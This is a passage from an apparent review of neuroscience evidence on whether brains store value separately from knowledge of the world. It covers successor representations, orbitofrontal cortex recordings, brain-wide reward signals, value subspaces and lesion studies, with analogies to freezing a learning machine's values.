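Three simple accounts don't fit these results. A learner with only stored values would not have changed its preference after either swap. A planner that knew about the changes would have handled both equally well, and a learner with only a successor representation would have missed the swap of links completely. Momennejad and colleagues got a good fit by combining a planner with a successor representation. Their combined model had two adjustable numbers and the simpler models had one, which made it easier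 to fit to the data. Still, no setting of either simpler model would have produced the pattern they saw.

It seems unlikely, given the second experiment, that people are simply worse at learning about links than about rewards. In this experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. The researchers recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had not learned the task. In one condition, a large new reward appeared in a final room that players had previously had no reason to enter. This changed the best choice in the middle room and the best first move, but it didn't change any links. People switched their first move less often in this condition than when the rewards changed without altering the best choice in the middle room, and they did about as badly as when the routes changed.

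### How past wants get into the map

The castle experiment also shows why $M$ and $r$ are less separate than the formula suggests. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* makes explicit that $M$ is always the table for a particular policy. $M$ predicts where the learner will go if it keeps behaving as it does now, and that behavior depends on what the learner has found rewarding.

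The building could also have a hallway with one door to room C, which is worth 10, and another to room E, which is worth 2. The learner always goes to C, so its table predicts one visit to C from the hallway and none to E. Then the reward in E rises to 30. When the learner compares the two rooms from the hallway, it will choose E. But the hallway still has a value of 10, because the learner's old preference for C is part of its knowledge, and the table still predicts that it will go there. If the learner first has to choose between the hallway and another room worth 15, it will pick the other room and miss the 30.

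Conversely, the hallway's value can change even when the building and the rewards do not. Suppose the learner falls into a habit of going to E while E is still worth only 2. The table will adapt to the habit, and the hallway's value will fall from 10 to 2. The learner would then start to avoid the hallway even if a designer had frozen $r$.

There are hints of this dependence in the brain. Place cells in the hippocampus mark an animal's location, but their activity also varies with reward and with how the animal usually moves. Some researchers take this as a sign that the hippocampus stores a predictive map. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies the same idea to latent learning, in which an animal learns its way around a place before it finds any reward there.

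### What freezing the rewards would fix

The formula $V = M \cdot r$ has the same form as the earlier readout $V = w \cdot \phi$, with a row of $M$ as the features and $r$ as the weights. Freezing $r$ therefore has the same advantage as freezing $w$ in the bakery example, since the learner's plans can change with the facts while C remains worth 10.

But a list of rewards for places mixes facts about the places with what the learner likes. Suppose D is worth 1 because it contains one loaf of bread, and somebody puts 20 loaves there. If the entry for D is frozen at 1, the learner will ignore the extra bread, even though it likes bread as much as before. The designer would do better to freeze the value of a loaf and let the learner keep updating how many loaves it expects to find. Its map would then have to predict the contents of rooms as well as visits to them, as in the successor features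 mentioned earlier.

A frozen list also has no entry for a room or a food that the learner first meets after the freeze. If the designer sets every missing entry to zero, the learner will be indifferent to anything new unless it leads to something already on the list. If she lets the learner fill in the missing entries from experience, its values are no longer fully frozen. Scoring outcomes by a few general features would avoid some of these gaps, because the learner could recognize a new kind of bread as bread. But its values would then depend on how well it recognized those features.

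After the salt experiment, a designer must also choose whether to freeze a number, such as −10 for salt, or a rule, such as "salt is bad unless the body lacks it". An animal with the frozen number might die of a sodium shortage even with salt nearby. The rule would protect it, but an observer might see its preferences reverse and conclude that the freeze had failed. A battery-powered machine would need a similar rule for electricity. To tell whether its values had changed, its makers would have to compare choices it made in the same internal state.

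Freezing $r$ also can't remove the influence of old wants on the map. If the designer corrects a bad entry in $r$ before freezing it, the values along familiar routes change immediately. But the learner still knows most about the places its old wants led it to, so its values for the rest of the building may stay wrong until it has behaved differently for a while.

### A map of the task in the orbitofrontal cortex

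Wilson and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the orbitofrontal cortex represents where an animal is in a task. This position, or *state*, can include things the animal can't see. Suppose a rat gets food only from the left lever for a while, then only from the right one, and the food keeps alternating this way without any signal. If the rat represents the two periods as separate states, it can keep what it learned in both and switch between them. Otherwise it has to unlearn what it last learned every time the food changes levers.

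Geoffrey Schoenbaum's group has developed this account. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex are one product of a more general map. In one imaging study they describe, people saw a face and a house in the same picture and judged whether one of them was young or old. When the age changed, they had to switch to judging the other. This rule created 16 kinds of trial, which people could identify only by keeping track of what had come before. The researchers could use activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to distinguish the 16 kinds more accurately than by guessing.

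Schoenbaum's group then tried to separate position from value in rats. The rats smelled 16 odors in four fixed sequences of six trials each, which gave 24 positions, and learned when to respond for a reward. The cells' activity prominently reflected the value of the current trial. But when the researchers separated out the part related to value, the remaining activity still showed where the rat was in the sequence. In another task, the cells distinguished between two sequences that offered the same reward at every point, even at points where the odor was also the same.

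Cells in this area can also learn connections that don't involve reward. When experimenters pair two neutral signals, such as a light and a tone, before giving any reward, the area's response to one signal comes to resemble its response to the other. Zhou and colleagues report this result in rats and people.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that the area only stores values. They are weaker evidence that value is only a by-product, because value was also prominent in the rats' neural activity, and researchers may be able to decode information that the rest of the brain doesn't use. Zhou and colleagues base the by-product claim partly on experiments in which silencing the area in well-trained rats left ordinary choices intact but disrupted the response to a recent change in a food's worth.

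They also object that most experiments that find value cells vary only one thing, such as the amount of juice, so a cell that tracks amount looks like a cell that tracks worth. They accept that the monkey experiments with two juices were a better test, but think two dimensions are still few.

The odor experiment is fairly encouraging about separation in code for someone who wants to freeze values, because the same group of cells carried value and position in forms that could be read out separately. Since the cells are shared, it is less encouraging about separation in place, and freezing the whole area to protect its value signal might also stop the learner from mapping new tasks.

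### Attributes in, value out

A map of the task doesn't explain where the values of the options come from. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, point out that most models of choice start with those values and explain only how the brain picks the best option. They think the harder problem is how the brain arrives at the values. They suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex computes them, and that this is why researchers find signals of both value and the task map there.

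They object to the idea that cells represent value the way cells in the visual system represent the speed of a moving light. A brain area can detect speed and pass it on because speed exists outside the brain. Value does not exist outside the brain, so if an area merely represented it, some other area would already have had to compute it.

Their second objection is that cells of this kind would each respond most to a particular value. Low and high values would activate different sets of cells of about the same size. Total activity would then stay roughly constant, but brain scans show that it rises slightly when people see things they like more.

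The proposed alternative is a small artificial network with two layers. The first represents an object's attributes, such as how tasty and how healthy a food is, and the second combines them. Cells elsewhere in the brain can then recover the value by taking a weighted sum of the second layer's activity. If a food scores 3 for taste and 2 for health, and the network gives taste a weight of 2 and health a weight of 1, its value is $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 = 8$. If a diner who has just read about heart disease gives health a weight of 3, the same food's value rises to 12.

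The network also helps explain why some cells in the area fire more for better options while others fire less. Imagine 100 cells, of which 52 fire one more spike for each extra unit of value and 48 fire one fewer. The total rises by only 4 spikes per unit, but another cell could recover the value accurately by adding the first group's spikes and subtracting the second's. A brain scan would show a weak positive signal, while recordings from single cells would show almost as many negative responses as positive ones.

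Pessiglione and Daunizeau ran simulations to test whether this picture fits real data. They varied the relative size of the two layers and the share of positive weights in the final sum, then kept only the networks whose total activity correlated with value about as weakly as it does in people (between 0.05 and 0.1). On average, 52.2% of the cells in those networks correlated positively with value, compared with 53.8% in an earlier set of recordings from monkeys.

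The match shows that findings from people and monkeys can fit the same mechanism, but the test isn't very demanding, since a wide range of networks passed it. The paper also doesn't claim that the orbitofrontal cortex is the only place where the brain constructs value.

If the brain works this way, a designer would naturally freeze the connections that turn attributes into value. The simulations are little help in finding those connections, because the correlations they reproduce do not depend on how the cells in the two layers are connected. Networks that weigh taste and health quite differently could therefore produce the same recordings.

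## How widely value signals are spread in the brain

Most of the recordings described so far come from the orbitofrontal cortex. Newer probes let researchers record from hundreds of brain regions while animals do the same task, and responses to reward turn up almost everywhere. A brain with a separate critic could produce much the same recordings, so they are at most weak evidence for the single-structure view, even though one might expect signals from a separate value component to stay in a few places.

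### Reward responses across the mouse brain

The largest survey comes from the International Brain Laboratory, in which 12 laboratories trained mice on the same standard task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to move it to the center by turning a wheel with its front paws. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. Some patches were vivid and others invisible, and the mice chose correctly on about 81% of trials.

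The researchers inserted 699 probes into 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 units. A unit can be one neuron or several whose signals the software couldn't separate, and only 75,708 units passed the checks for a single neuron. The main analyses use 62,857 of these, from 201 regions.

To look for responses to reward, the researchers counted spikes in the 200 milliseconds after the water or the noise. They then used a simple statistical model to tell from one region's spikes whether the mouse had just earned water. This worked in nearly every region, and in many of them the model was almost always right. When the researchers tested neurons one at a time, they found significant responses in all but a handful of regions. They found significant responses in every region when they pooled each region's neurons across sessions.

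Other information was less widespread. About 4% of neurons tracked which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel, and 0.5% tracked which side the patch was on. Reward explained more of the variation in neurons' activity than any other event in the trial, but still less than 1% on average.

An earlier study, *Ubiquity and Specificity of Reinforcement Signals throughout the Human Brain* (Vickery, Chun and Lee, 2011), found something similar in people. The researchers scanned people playing matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors against a computer. They could tell whether a player had won or lost from activity patterns in nearly every brain region, but could tell what the player had chosen from far fewer.

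### Expectations about the patch

In the mouse task, the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for 20 to 100 trials, and then the favored side switched without any signal. The mice learned to use this pattern, choosing correctly 58.7% of the time even when the patch was invisible. A simulated player that estimated the odds as well as possible, and chose each side in proportion to them, scored 61.1%.

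Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, looked for this estimate of the odds in the half second or so before the patch appeared. They found it in 73 of 242 regions (about 30%). After they added brain imaging data and corrected for the number of tests, 58 regions (24%) remained, including the primary visual cortex and motor areas as well as the orbitofrontal cortex.

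In this task, an estimate of where a patch will appear, which seems like knowledge, is hard to distinguish from value. Suppose the patch is invisible and has an 80% chance of being on the right. Turning the wheel in the correct direction for a patch on the right then has an 80% chance of earning water. A neuron that tracks one of these probabilities also tracks the other, so the recordings can't show whether it represents the patch's likely location or the value of the wheel turn.

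### Six regions compared

A signal can be present in every brain region but much clearer in some than in others. Soma, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Distribution of Reward Representation in the Cortical and Hippocampal Regions*, compared six brain regions in 33 rats. Each rat held down two pedals for at least a second and then released one. In each block of trials, releasing one pedal earned sweetened water and releasing the other produced an error sound. The rewarded pedal switched between blocks.

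For each neuron, the researchers averaged its activity over rewarded trials and, separately, over unrewarded ones. They then trained programs to tell which kind of trial an average came from. Guessing would be right about half the time. The best program for each region scored as follows:

| Region | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hippocampus, upper (dorsal) part | 81% |
| Hippocampus, lower (ventral) part | 81% |
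| Lateral entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus | 77% |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 69% |
| Secondary motor cortex | 66% |
| Primary motor cortex | 64% |

The order was much the same for nearly every type of program the researchers tried. Neurons in the upper hippocampus tended to fire in a burst just after the reward, while those in the lower part tended to fire less. In the secondary motor cortex, average firing hardly differed between the two kinds of trial, so the programs had to rely on subtler differences in spike timing.

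Soma and colleagues say that the hippocampus "predicted" reward best, but the programs relied heavily on activity from after the rat had received the water or heard the error sound, so they were mostly identifying outcomes that had already happened.

### Receiving a reward and forecasting one

The mouse map has the same limitation, because a response to water in the 200 milliseconds after it arrives is closer to the reward $r$ than to the critic's forecast $V$. In the bakery example, it corresponds to the taste of the roll, not the lift in mood at the street corner. Reward signals could therefore reach every region of a brain even if only one region held its forecasts.

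Härmson, Grennan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level encoding of reward, effort and choice across the frontal cortex*, came closer to measuring a forecast. A sound indicated how much reward was waiting at the far end of a corridor, from none to a large amount, and barriers determined how much effort a rat would need to reach it. The rat could go for the reward or turn it down. The researchers recorded neurons in four rats while the rats were still deciding, so the neurons could not have been responding to the reward itself.

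In all five recorded regions of the frontal cortex and basal ganglia, some neurons tracked the amount of reward on offer. These neurons were more common in two of the basal ganglia regions than in the other three regions. Many of these neurons also tracked the effort required or the choice the rat went on to make. Forecasts of reward seem to be fairly widespread too, at least in these circuits, although five regions are far fewer than 201.

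In a follow-up test, rats accepted fewer offers right after an hour of free food. Recordings from rats in that state would help show whether the neurons track the amount on offer or its current value to the animal.

### Movement

When mice received water as a reward, they licked, and activity in many brain regions rose and fell in time with the licking, about ten times a second. Meshulam and colleagues suspect that movement accounts for more of the response than anything more abstract about reward. Sound also contributes, since the water valve clicks and the error noise is loud. To separate reward from licking, the researchers suggest stimulating the dopamine system directly, so that the mouse has nothing to lick, or comparing the same licking movements before and after the mouse has drunk its fill.

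Movement signals are widespread. Wheel speed could be read from activity in 163 of the 201 regions. More general changes, such as a rise in arousal when the animal moves, may also affect the whole brain at once.

Correcting for movement is difficult. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) filmed mice licking left or right and used the video to predict the activity of more than 50,000 neurons. A network trained on the whole video explained over four times as much of that activity as the positions of the nose, tongue and jaw did. A researcher who corrects only for a few tracked body parts could therefore leave a lot of movement-related activity in the data and mistake it for value.

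In the same study, movement signals appeared in every region but were strongest near the parts of the brain that control the muscles. In the medulla, which controls movements of the face and mouth, activity also tended to come before the movement it was related to. Few people would take the spread of movement signals as evidence against a specialized motor system, and the spread of reward signals is no better as evidence against a specialized critic.

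### Slow drift

A neuron's firing can drift over an hour of recording for reasons unrelated to the task, for example because the probe moves slightly. An animal's estimates of value also change slowly as it learns. Two slowly changing quantities often rise and fall together by chance.

Many researchers believe that neurons in the striatum track how much reward to expect from each available action. To find them, they usually look for neurons whose firing follows the estimated value of exactly one action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) showed in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* that this method can be misleading. They simulated a learner that chose between two actions while the chances of reward changed from block to block. They also simulated neurons that had nothing to do with the learner. Each neuron's firing rate started at 2.5 spikes a second and drifted at random, typically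 by about 0.1 spikes a second from one trial to the next.

The standard test labeled 42% of these random neurons as action-value neurons. If the trials had been independent, the figure would have been slightly under 10%. The test picked out the same share, 42%, of simulated neurons that really did track the value of an action. It goes wrong because it assumes that trials are independent, when a drifting neuron's firing on one trial mostly repeats its firing on the trial before.

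The standard test can also mislabel a neuron as an action-value neuron when the neuron tracks how likely the animal is to choose an action. That likelihood depends on the values of both actions, but with noisy data the test may detect a link with only one of them. Even a learner that stores ways of acting and never computes action values could therefore appear to have action-value neurons.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a stricter test to recordings in which earlier researchers had found action-value neurons, and detected none. They conclude that whether the striatum has such neurons is still an open question. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* responds to their criticism and argues that action-value signals are real and appear in many brain regions.

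Drift is less of a problem for the mouse reward map, because water and noise can alternate from one trial to the next. It is a serious problem for the expectation about the patch, which changes slowly. Findling and colleagues therefore generated sequences of trials that the mouse had never seen and tried to read the matching expectations from its real brain activity. Any success with these invented sequences had to come from drift or chance, so they counted a recording only if decoding worked better with the real sequence than with at least 95% of the invented ones.

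### One source and many readers

A signal found across the brain may still come from one place. In the mouse map, a few areas responded to feedback first, then most of the others responded at roughly the same time. Meshulam and colleagues think this could reflect a common signal broadcast across the brain.

Dopamine neurons are one possible source of widespread value signals, since their branches reach many regions. VIP interneurons, a type of inhibitory cell in the cortex, may help pass these signals on. *Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment* reports that both reward and punishment rapidly activated most of these cells in dozens of cortical regions while mice were learning a task with sounds. VIP interneurons inhibit other inhibitory cells, so they can release nearby neurons from inhibition. This may be how a reward signal influences what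 each region learns.

Software can work the same way. Suppose a programmer builds a learner with 200 modules, one of which is the critic, and sends the prediction error $\delta$ to all of them. Someone who recorded from the modules would find a response to reward in all 200, even though the critic's weights are in a single file. The programmer could freeze that file and let the other 199 modules keep learning.

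The recordings would look much the same if each of the 200 modules had learned its own small set of values. To tell the two designs apart, a researcher would have to find which connections change when an animal comes to like something, which a map of activity doesn't show.

### Value as a direction in joint activity

Value could also be distinct without having its own cells. The same cells might carry both value and other information, just as the sum and the difference of two firing rates can carry separate signals.

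Consider two cells in the brain of an animal that sees one offer on its left and another on its right. Cell 1 fires one extra spike for each unit of value on the left and 0.6 extra spikes for each unit on the right. Cell 2 fires 0.8 extra spikes for each unit on the right.

| Offers | Extra spikes, cell 1 | Extra spikes, cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left offer worth 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Right offer worth 10 | 6 | 8 |
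| Both offers together | 11 | 8 |

If we plot cell 1's spikes on one axis and cell 2's on the other, left offers of different values lie along one line and right offers along another. Each line is a *direction* in the cells' joint activity, or more generally a *subspace*. Another part of the brain could recover both values from the totals of 11 spikes in cell 1 and 8 in cell 2. Only right offers affect cell 2, so the right offer is worth $8/0.8 = 10$. That offer accounts for 6 of cell 1's spikes, leaving 5 for the left offer.

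If both offers used the same direction, the animal couldn't tell a 5 on the left and a 10 on the right from the reverse. If the directions were at right angles, the animal could separate the offers easily, but anything it learned about reading value on the left would be useless on the right. The directions in the example are in between, so a cell that had learned to read left offers from cell 1 alone would underestimate right offers, reading a 10 as a 6 and a 5 as a 3, but would still rank them correctly.

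Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, found in-between directions like these in monkeys. Six macaques chose between two gambles shown one after the other on opposite sides of a screen. Each gamble offered some chance of a small or large amount of juice. The researchers recorded from 929 neurons in five regions associated with reward, including the orbitofrontal cortex and the lower part of the striatum. They used each monkey's choices to work out how much each gamble was worth to it.

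All five regions encoded the values of left and right offers along different directions. In four of them, the directions overlapped, so part of the code for value was the same for both offers. In the fifth, the posterior cingulate cortex, toward the back of the brain, the overlap was too small to distinguish from zero.

The monkeys' mistakes suggest that the brain uses this code. When a monkey chose the worse gamble, its neural activity tended to look as if the values of the left and right offers had been swapped. A related paper, *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, reports that the monkeys' accuracy varied from session to session with how well the two directions were separated.

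Hayden co-authored the 2023 study, and he and Niv dispute that the orbitofrontal cortex holds economic values. In that study, "value" means a number the researchers estimated from the monkeys' choices, so the results don't settle whether the cells represent worth or preference.

### Why a direction is hard to freeze

Finding the direction that carries value shows where the computed value appears, but not where the brain stores the information needed to compute it. The connections that turn "a 60% chance of a large drink" into five extra spikes could be anywhere upstream, and some may also help represent what the offer is or where it appeared.

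The direction can also fail if the cells keep learning. Suppose the animal learns something about rain that makes cell 1 fire two extra spikes whenever it rains. On a wet day, the same two offers produce totals of 13 and 8. A reader with the old weights would compute a value of 7 for the left offer, although the offer had not changed.

This is unavoidable with only two cells, because any change in their firing alters at least one of the two readings. If there were a third cell, the animal could use it to represent rain, and the reader could ignore that cell. A large network has many more cells to spare, but a designer would still need a learning rule that kept new knowledge out of the directions used for value.

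She might also have several directions to protect, because in the monkeys the code for value changed with the side of the screen and with whether an offer came first or second. Only causal tests can show whether the rest of the brain reads value from the directions that researchers find.

### Pessoa's objection to the labels

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa doubts that anyone should sort brain regions into emotional and cognitive ones. In *On the relationship between emotion and cognition* (2008), he argues that regions assigned to one category also contribute to the other. The amygdala, for example, influences attention and perception, and parts of the prefrontal cortex that support working memory also respond to emotion and motivation. Some regions have so many connections that they combine emotional and cognitive information. In his view, complex behavior comes from changing combinations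 of regions, none of which is specifically emotional or cognitive.

Emotion and cognition don't correspond exactly to value and knowledge, but much of his argument still applies. The mouse map gives it some support. Meshulam and colleagues looked at how activity in one region helped to predict activity in another, and the influence mostly seemed to run both ways. They also say their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems handles a given behavior.

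The usual reply to Pessoa is that parts with many connections can still do different jobs. The critics in Byrnes's model and in DreamerV2, a game-playing program, both rely on a world model, but each critic has its own weights and teaching signal. Pessoa's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that value and knowledge are located in different parts of the brain than against the idea that they are learned separately.

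The reply shows only that a densely connected brain could have a separate critic. Finding out whether it does requires knowing how its cells are organized, and the rat corridor experiment provides some evidence. Härmson and colleagues found 618 groups of neurons that repeatedly fired together within 25 milliseconds. About 83% of the groups lay within a single region, more than expected by chance. Nearly half tracked the reward on offer, the effort required or the rat's choice. But a group that tracked one of these, such as reward, often included neurons that individually tracked something else.

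## Whether damage can remove value and spare knowledge

A recording can show that certain cells are active when an animal values something, but not that the animal needs those cells to value it. The cells may only be receiving a copy of a signal from elsewhere. Researchers test whether the cells are needed by studying people with brain injuries and by silencing or stimulating cells in animals. If value and knowledge depend on different parts of the brain, some injury should remove one and leave the other intact.

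One such patient would be weak evidence, because the lost ability might just be the harder of the two. A tired student makes mistakes in long division before she makes them in addition, even if she uses the same parts of her brain for both. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which one injury removes the first ability and spares the second, while a different injury does the reverse. Difficulty alone can't explain both patterns. The logic is the same as in Sternberg's test for modules, with injuries in place of experimental manipulations.

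### Three patients and a loud noise

The best-known human example uses fear conditioning. *Contributions of the Amygdala to Emotion Processing* (Phelps and LeDoux, 2005) describes how this works in rats. A rat hears a tone and gets an electric shock. After some pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and changes its blood pressure. Signals about the tone and the shock reach the same cells in one part of the amygdala, and another part triggers the response.

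In *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge* (1995), Bechara, Tranel and colleagues tested three patients. The researchers repeatedly followed certain sights or sounds with a startling noise. They then measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, to see whether those sights or sounds alone caused a bodily reaction. They also tested whether the patients knew which sights or sounds had come before the noise.

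One patient, S.M., has a rare genetic disease that destroyed her amygdala on both sides. She learned which signals predicted a noise, but her skin didn't react to them. A second patient, who had lost the hippocampus on both sides, had normal skin reactions to the signals but didn't learn which ones predicted the noise. A third, with damage to both structures, did neither.

Three patients are too few to show how large such effects usually are. But one clear case is enough to prove that a person can learn which signal predicts a noise without learning to sweat at that signal, and a second is enough to prove the reverse. The third patient adds less, because almost any theory would allow that a large injury could remove both abilities.

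Which part of the brain is responsible is less certain. *Patient SM*, a page of notes from How Emotions Are Made, points out that S.M.'s brain is also abnormal in parts of the cortex closely connected to the amygdala. Phelps and LeDoux warn that human brain injuries almost always affect neighboring structures, and that the brain may have had years to compensate before anyone tests it. Still, the finding about the amygdala doesn't depend on S.M. alone. *Impaired fear conditioning following unilateral temporal lobectomy in humans* (LaBar, LeDoux and colleagues, 1995) found weaker conditioning in people who had had part of one temporal lobe surgically removed. According to *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing*, such patients could also say which signal predicted the shock.

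Which region is needed also depends on timing. In *Double Dissociation of Amygdala and Hippocampal Contributions*, Raybuck and Lattal (2011) temporarily silenced each region in mice. Silencing the amygdala impaired learning when a signal overlapped with a shock, but not when there was a gap between the two. Silencing the upper hippocampus impaired learning only when there was a gap. So the amygdala isn't the only place where a brain can attach alarm to a signal.

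Whether a sweaty palm counts as value is debatable. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that a conditioned reaction can be a direct link from a stimulus to a response, with no emotional state in between. In Byrnes's terms, S.M. may have lost a thought assessor for alarm, which is different from the critic.

But her injury also changed her behavior. When Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues showed her live snakes (*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, 2011), she went up to them, even though she had often said that she hated snakes.

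Amygdala injuries affect decisions about money as well. In *Different contributions of the human amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex to decision-making*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues used a card game in which some decks paid well at first but lost money over time, while others paid less but came out ahead. Patients with injuries to the amygdala or to the lower middle part of the frontal lobe chose badly. Healthy players learn to sweat before a risky choice, but neither group of patients did. The frontal patients still reacted when they won or lost, and they could learn to react to a picture that came before a loud noise, while the amygdala patients could do neither. Perhaps the amygdala attaches a reaction to an event, and the frontal region brings the reaction back while a person is deciding.

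### Injuries in infancy and in adulthood

Injuries to this frontal region, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, can severely affect adults who had been doing well. Bechara describes patients whose intellect is largely intact but who have trouble planning their day and choosing friends, partners and activities. They often lose money and standing as a result. Yet they can still state the social rules they fail to follow, as Saver and Damasio reported in 1991. These cases are about as close as human injuries come to removing value and sparing knowledge.

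Injuries in infancy may have different effects from injuries in adulthood. In 1999 a team in Iowa described two young adults, a woman who was run over by a vehicle at 15 months old and a man who had a tumor removed from his right frontal lobe at three months old. Both scored normally on tests of basic mental ability, and both had attentive parents and well-adjusted siblings. They stole, lied and threatened people, and neither showed any guilt. The team had studied more than 25 patients who suffered similar injuries as adults, and those patients generally didn't behave this way.

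The two also did badly on tests of moral knowledge. They approached moral dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do, and could think of few ways to settle a conflict between people. Patients injured as adults usually know the answers to such questions. The researchers suggested that the two had never learned them, because the injury had disrupted the rewards and punishments from which children learn social rules.

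Two cases are weak evidence, particularly since one injury affected both sides of the brain and the other only the right. Both patients also failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, so they may have had a wider problem with planning or with learning from feedback. The moral tests also measured more than knowledge, since someone who doesn't care how other people feel might leave their feelings out of an answer even if he knew about them.

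S.M.'s amygdala damage began very early in life. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* notes that she couldn't recognize fear in pictures of faces, while people whose amygdala was damaged later could. She may therefore have needed a working amygdala to learn what fear looks like, but not to remember it. The same review mentions a simpler explanation, which is that people with amygdala damage fail to use the information in other people's eyes. S.M.'s problem might then be with looking rather than with knowledge.

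Animal experiments give firmer evidence that value affects what a brain learns. Cells in a rat's auditory cortex each respond most to a particular pitch. Phelps and LeDoux report that if a slightly different pitch comes before a shock several times, the tuning of some cells shifts towards that pitch and can stay there for weeks. This doesn't happen if researchers have damaged or silenced the amygdala. In the formula $V = w \cdot \phi$, the rat's alarm has changed the features $\phi$ themselves. Amygdala damage has a similar effect on human memory. Most people forget exciting material more slowly than dull material, but people with amygdala damage forget both at about the same rate.

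If brains need value to gain some kinds of knowledge but not to keep it, a designer has a reason to freeze a machine's values late. By then the machine would have learned about promises, embarrassment and other things it might never have studied closely if they hadn't mattered to it. But waiting also gives its desires more time to fit the errors in its reward signal. The cases of the two injured infants don't show how late the designer should freeze the machine's values.

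### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Matthew Gardner and colleagues had six rats choose between different numbers of flavored pellets, a version of the task in which monkeys choose between juices. If a rat offered one banana pellet or two grain pellets picks each option equally often, a banana pellet is worth two grain pellets to it, and its *indifference point* is 2. The researchers had put a light-sensitive protein into cells in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex so that a laser could silence them while the rat was deciding.

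Over 50 sessions, the average indifference point was 1.649 with the laser off and 1.650 with it on. Silencing did not make the rats' choices more random, and it did not make rats that preferred banana to grain and grain to bacon start choosing bacon over banana. The same laboratory had silenced the outer part of the area in 2017, also without affecting choices.

A result like this means little if the silencing didn't work, and the journal eLife at first rejected the paper over doubts that it had. One reviewer thought that the tests had started two or three weeks after the injection that delivered the protein, which might have been too soon. Gardner and colleagues replied that they had waited seven or eight weeks, and that the laser had no effect at the beginning, middle or end of the eight weeks of testing. The laser also quietened cells in slices of the rats' brains, and it made rats give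 up sooner when each new pellet required more lever presses, though only by about two trials.

Another reviewer asked how large an effect the experiment could have missed, and the researchers answered that it could have missed a change of roughly a tenth in the rats' preferences. They also conceded that they knew of no treatment that had ever shifted the indifference point in this task. The most serious doubt was that, after so much practice with these choices, the rats may no longer have needed to work out what the pellets were worth. The results were the same in roughly the first third of each session, but the researchers agreed that this wasn't a fair test because the rats already knew the pairs.

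Later experiments from the same laboratory address some of these doubts. Zhou and colleagues report that feeding rats one kind of pellet before the test did shift their choices, and that silencing the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted this shift. Another experiment, from 2020, offered rats familiar pellets in new pairs. Rats with the area silenced took longer to settle on a preference. It seems a rat can repeat an old choice without this area but needs it to work out a new one efficiently.

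Zhou and colleagues also list tasks that depend on the area even though they involve no difference in value. For example, a rat with the area intact can learn from a change in the flavor of its reward even if it likes both flavors equally, but a rat without it can't. Damage there therefore removes some knowledge along with some value, as one would expect if the area holds a map of the task.

### Results that point the other way

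*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that mice do need the outer part of the area to choose between drinks. However, the mice chose by smell and the injections had spread beyond the target, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the laser had interfered with smelling rather than choosing. Zhou and colleagues point out that the exceptions to their results come from animals with less training or from experiments that overactivated the area.

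The stimulation experiments on monkeys by Ballesta and colleagues belong to the second group. They contradict the rat results less directly than they seem to, because stimulating an area can disrupt a choice that the brain could have made without it. Conversely, if another region takes over when an area is silenced, the silenced area can seem uninvolved in choices it normally helps make.

An experiment by Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) suggests another way to reconcile the findings. They found that value signals in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex drove learning rather than choice, much like the critic in Hayden and Niv's four-lever example. If so, silencing the area during a well-practiced choice should have little effect, as Gardner's group found.

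An experiment in monkeys separated learning a new value from using it. In *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, researchers let five monkeys eat their fill of one food and then choose between images that led to that food or to another. They injected a drug that temporarily silences cells, either before the meal or after it. Two patches of orbitofrontal cortex, about five millimeters apart, had different roles. The rear patch, area 13, had to be active while a monkey was eating its fill, but not afterwards. The front patch, area 11, had to be active while the monkey chose. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* adds that the orbitofrontal cortex updates values together with the amygdala.

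Even this kind of updating does not seem to depend on a single brain area. In *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, Panayi and Killcross (2018) damaged the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats and then made a food less attractive. The rats did not adjust their responses to a signal for the food, but they adjusted normally when they had to work for it.

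### Which views the injuries support

Byrnes places the critic in his model mainly in the striatum, so injuries to the amygdala or the orbitofrontal cortex don't test it directly. The human cases fit his broader picture of many learned predictors, because an injury can remove one reaction while sparing others and knowledge of the relevant facts. They count against the view that value and knowledge are inseparable at every level, although one large learned structure could still have parts that fail separately.

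The single-structure view best fits cases in which damage to value also harms knowledge or reasoning. The two people injured as infants may be examples. Another is R.M., a man with extensive damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and the tip of the temporal lobe. He was much worse at reasoning about rules of exchange ("if you take the benefit, you must meet the requirement") than about rules of safety ("if you do something dangerous, take this precaution"), although healthy people found the two equally hard. Areas that deal with value may therefore contribute to some reasoning. But it is not obvious that damage to a single undivided structure would cause such a narrow loss.

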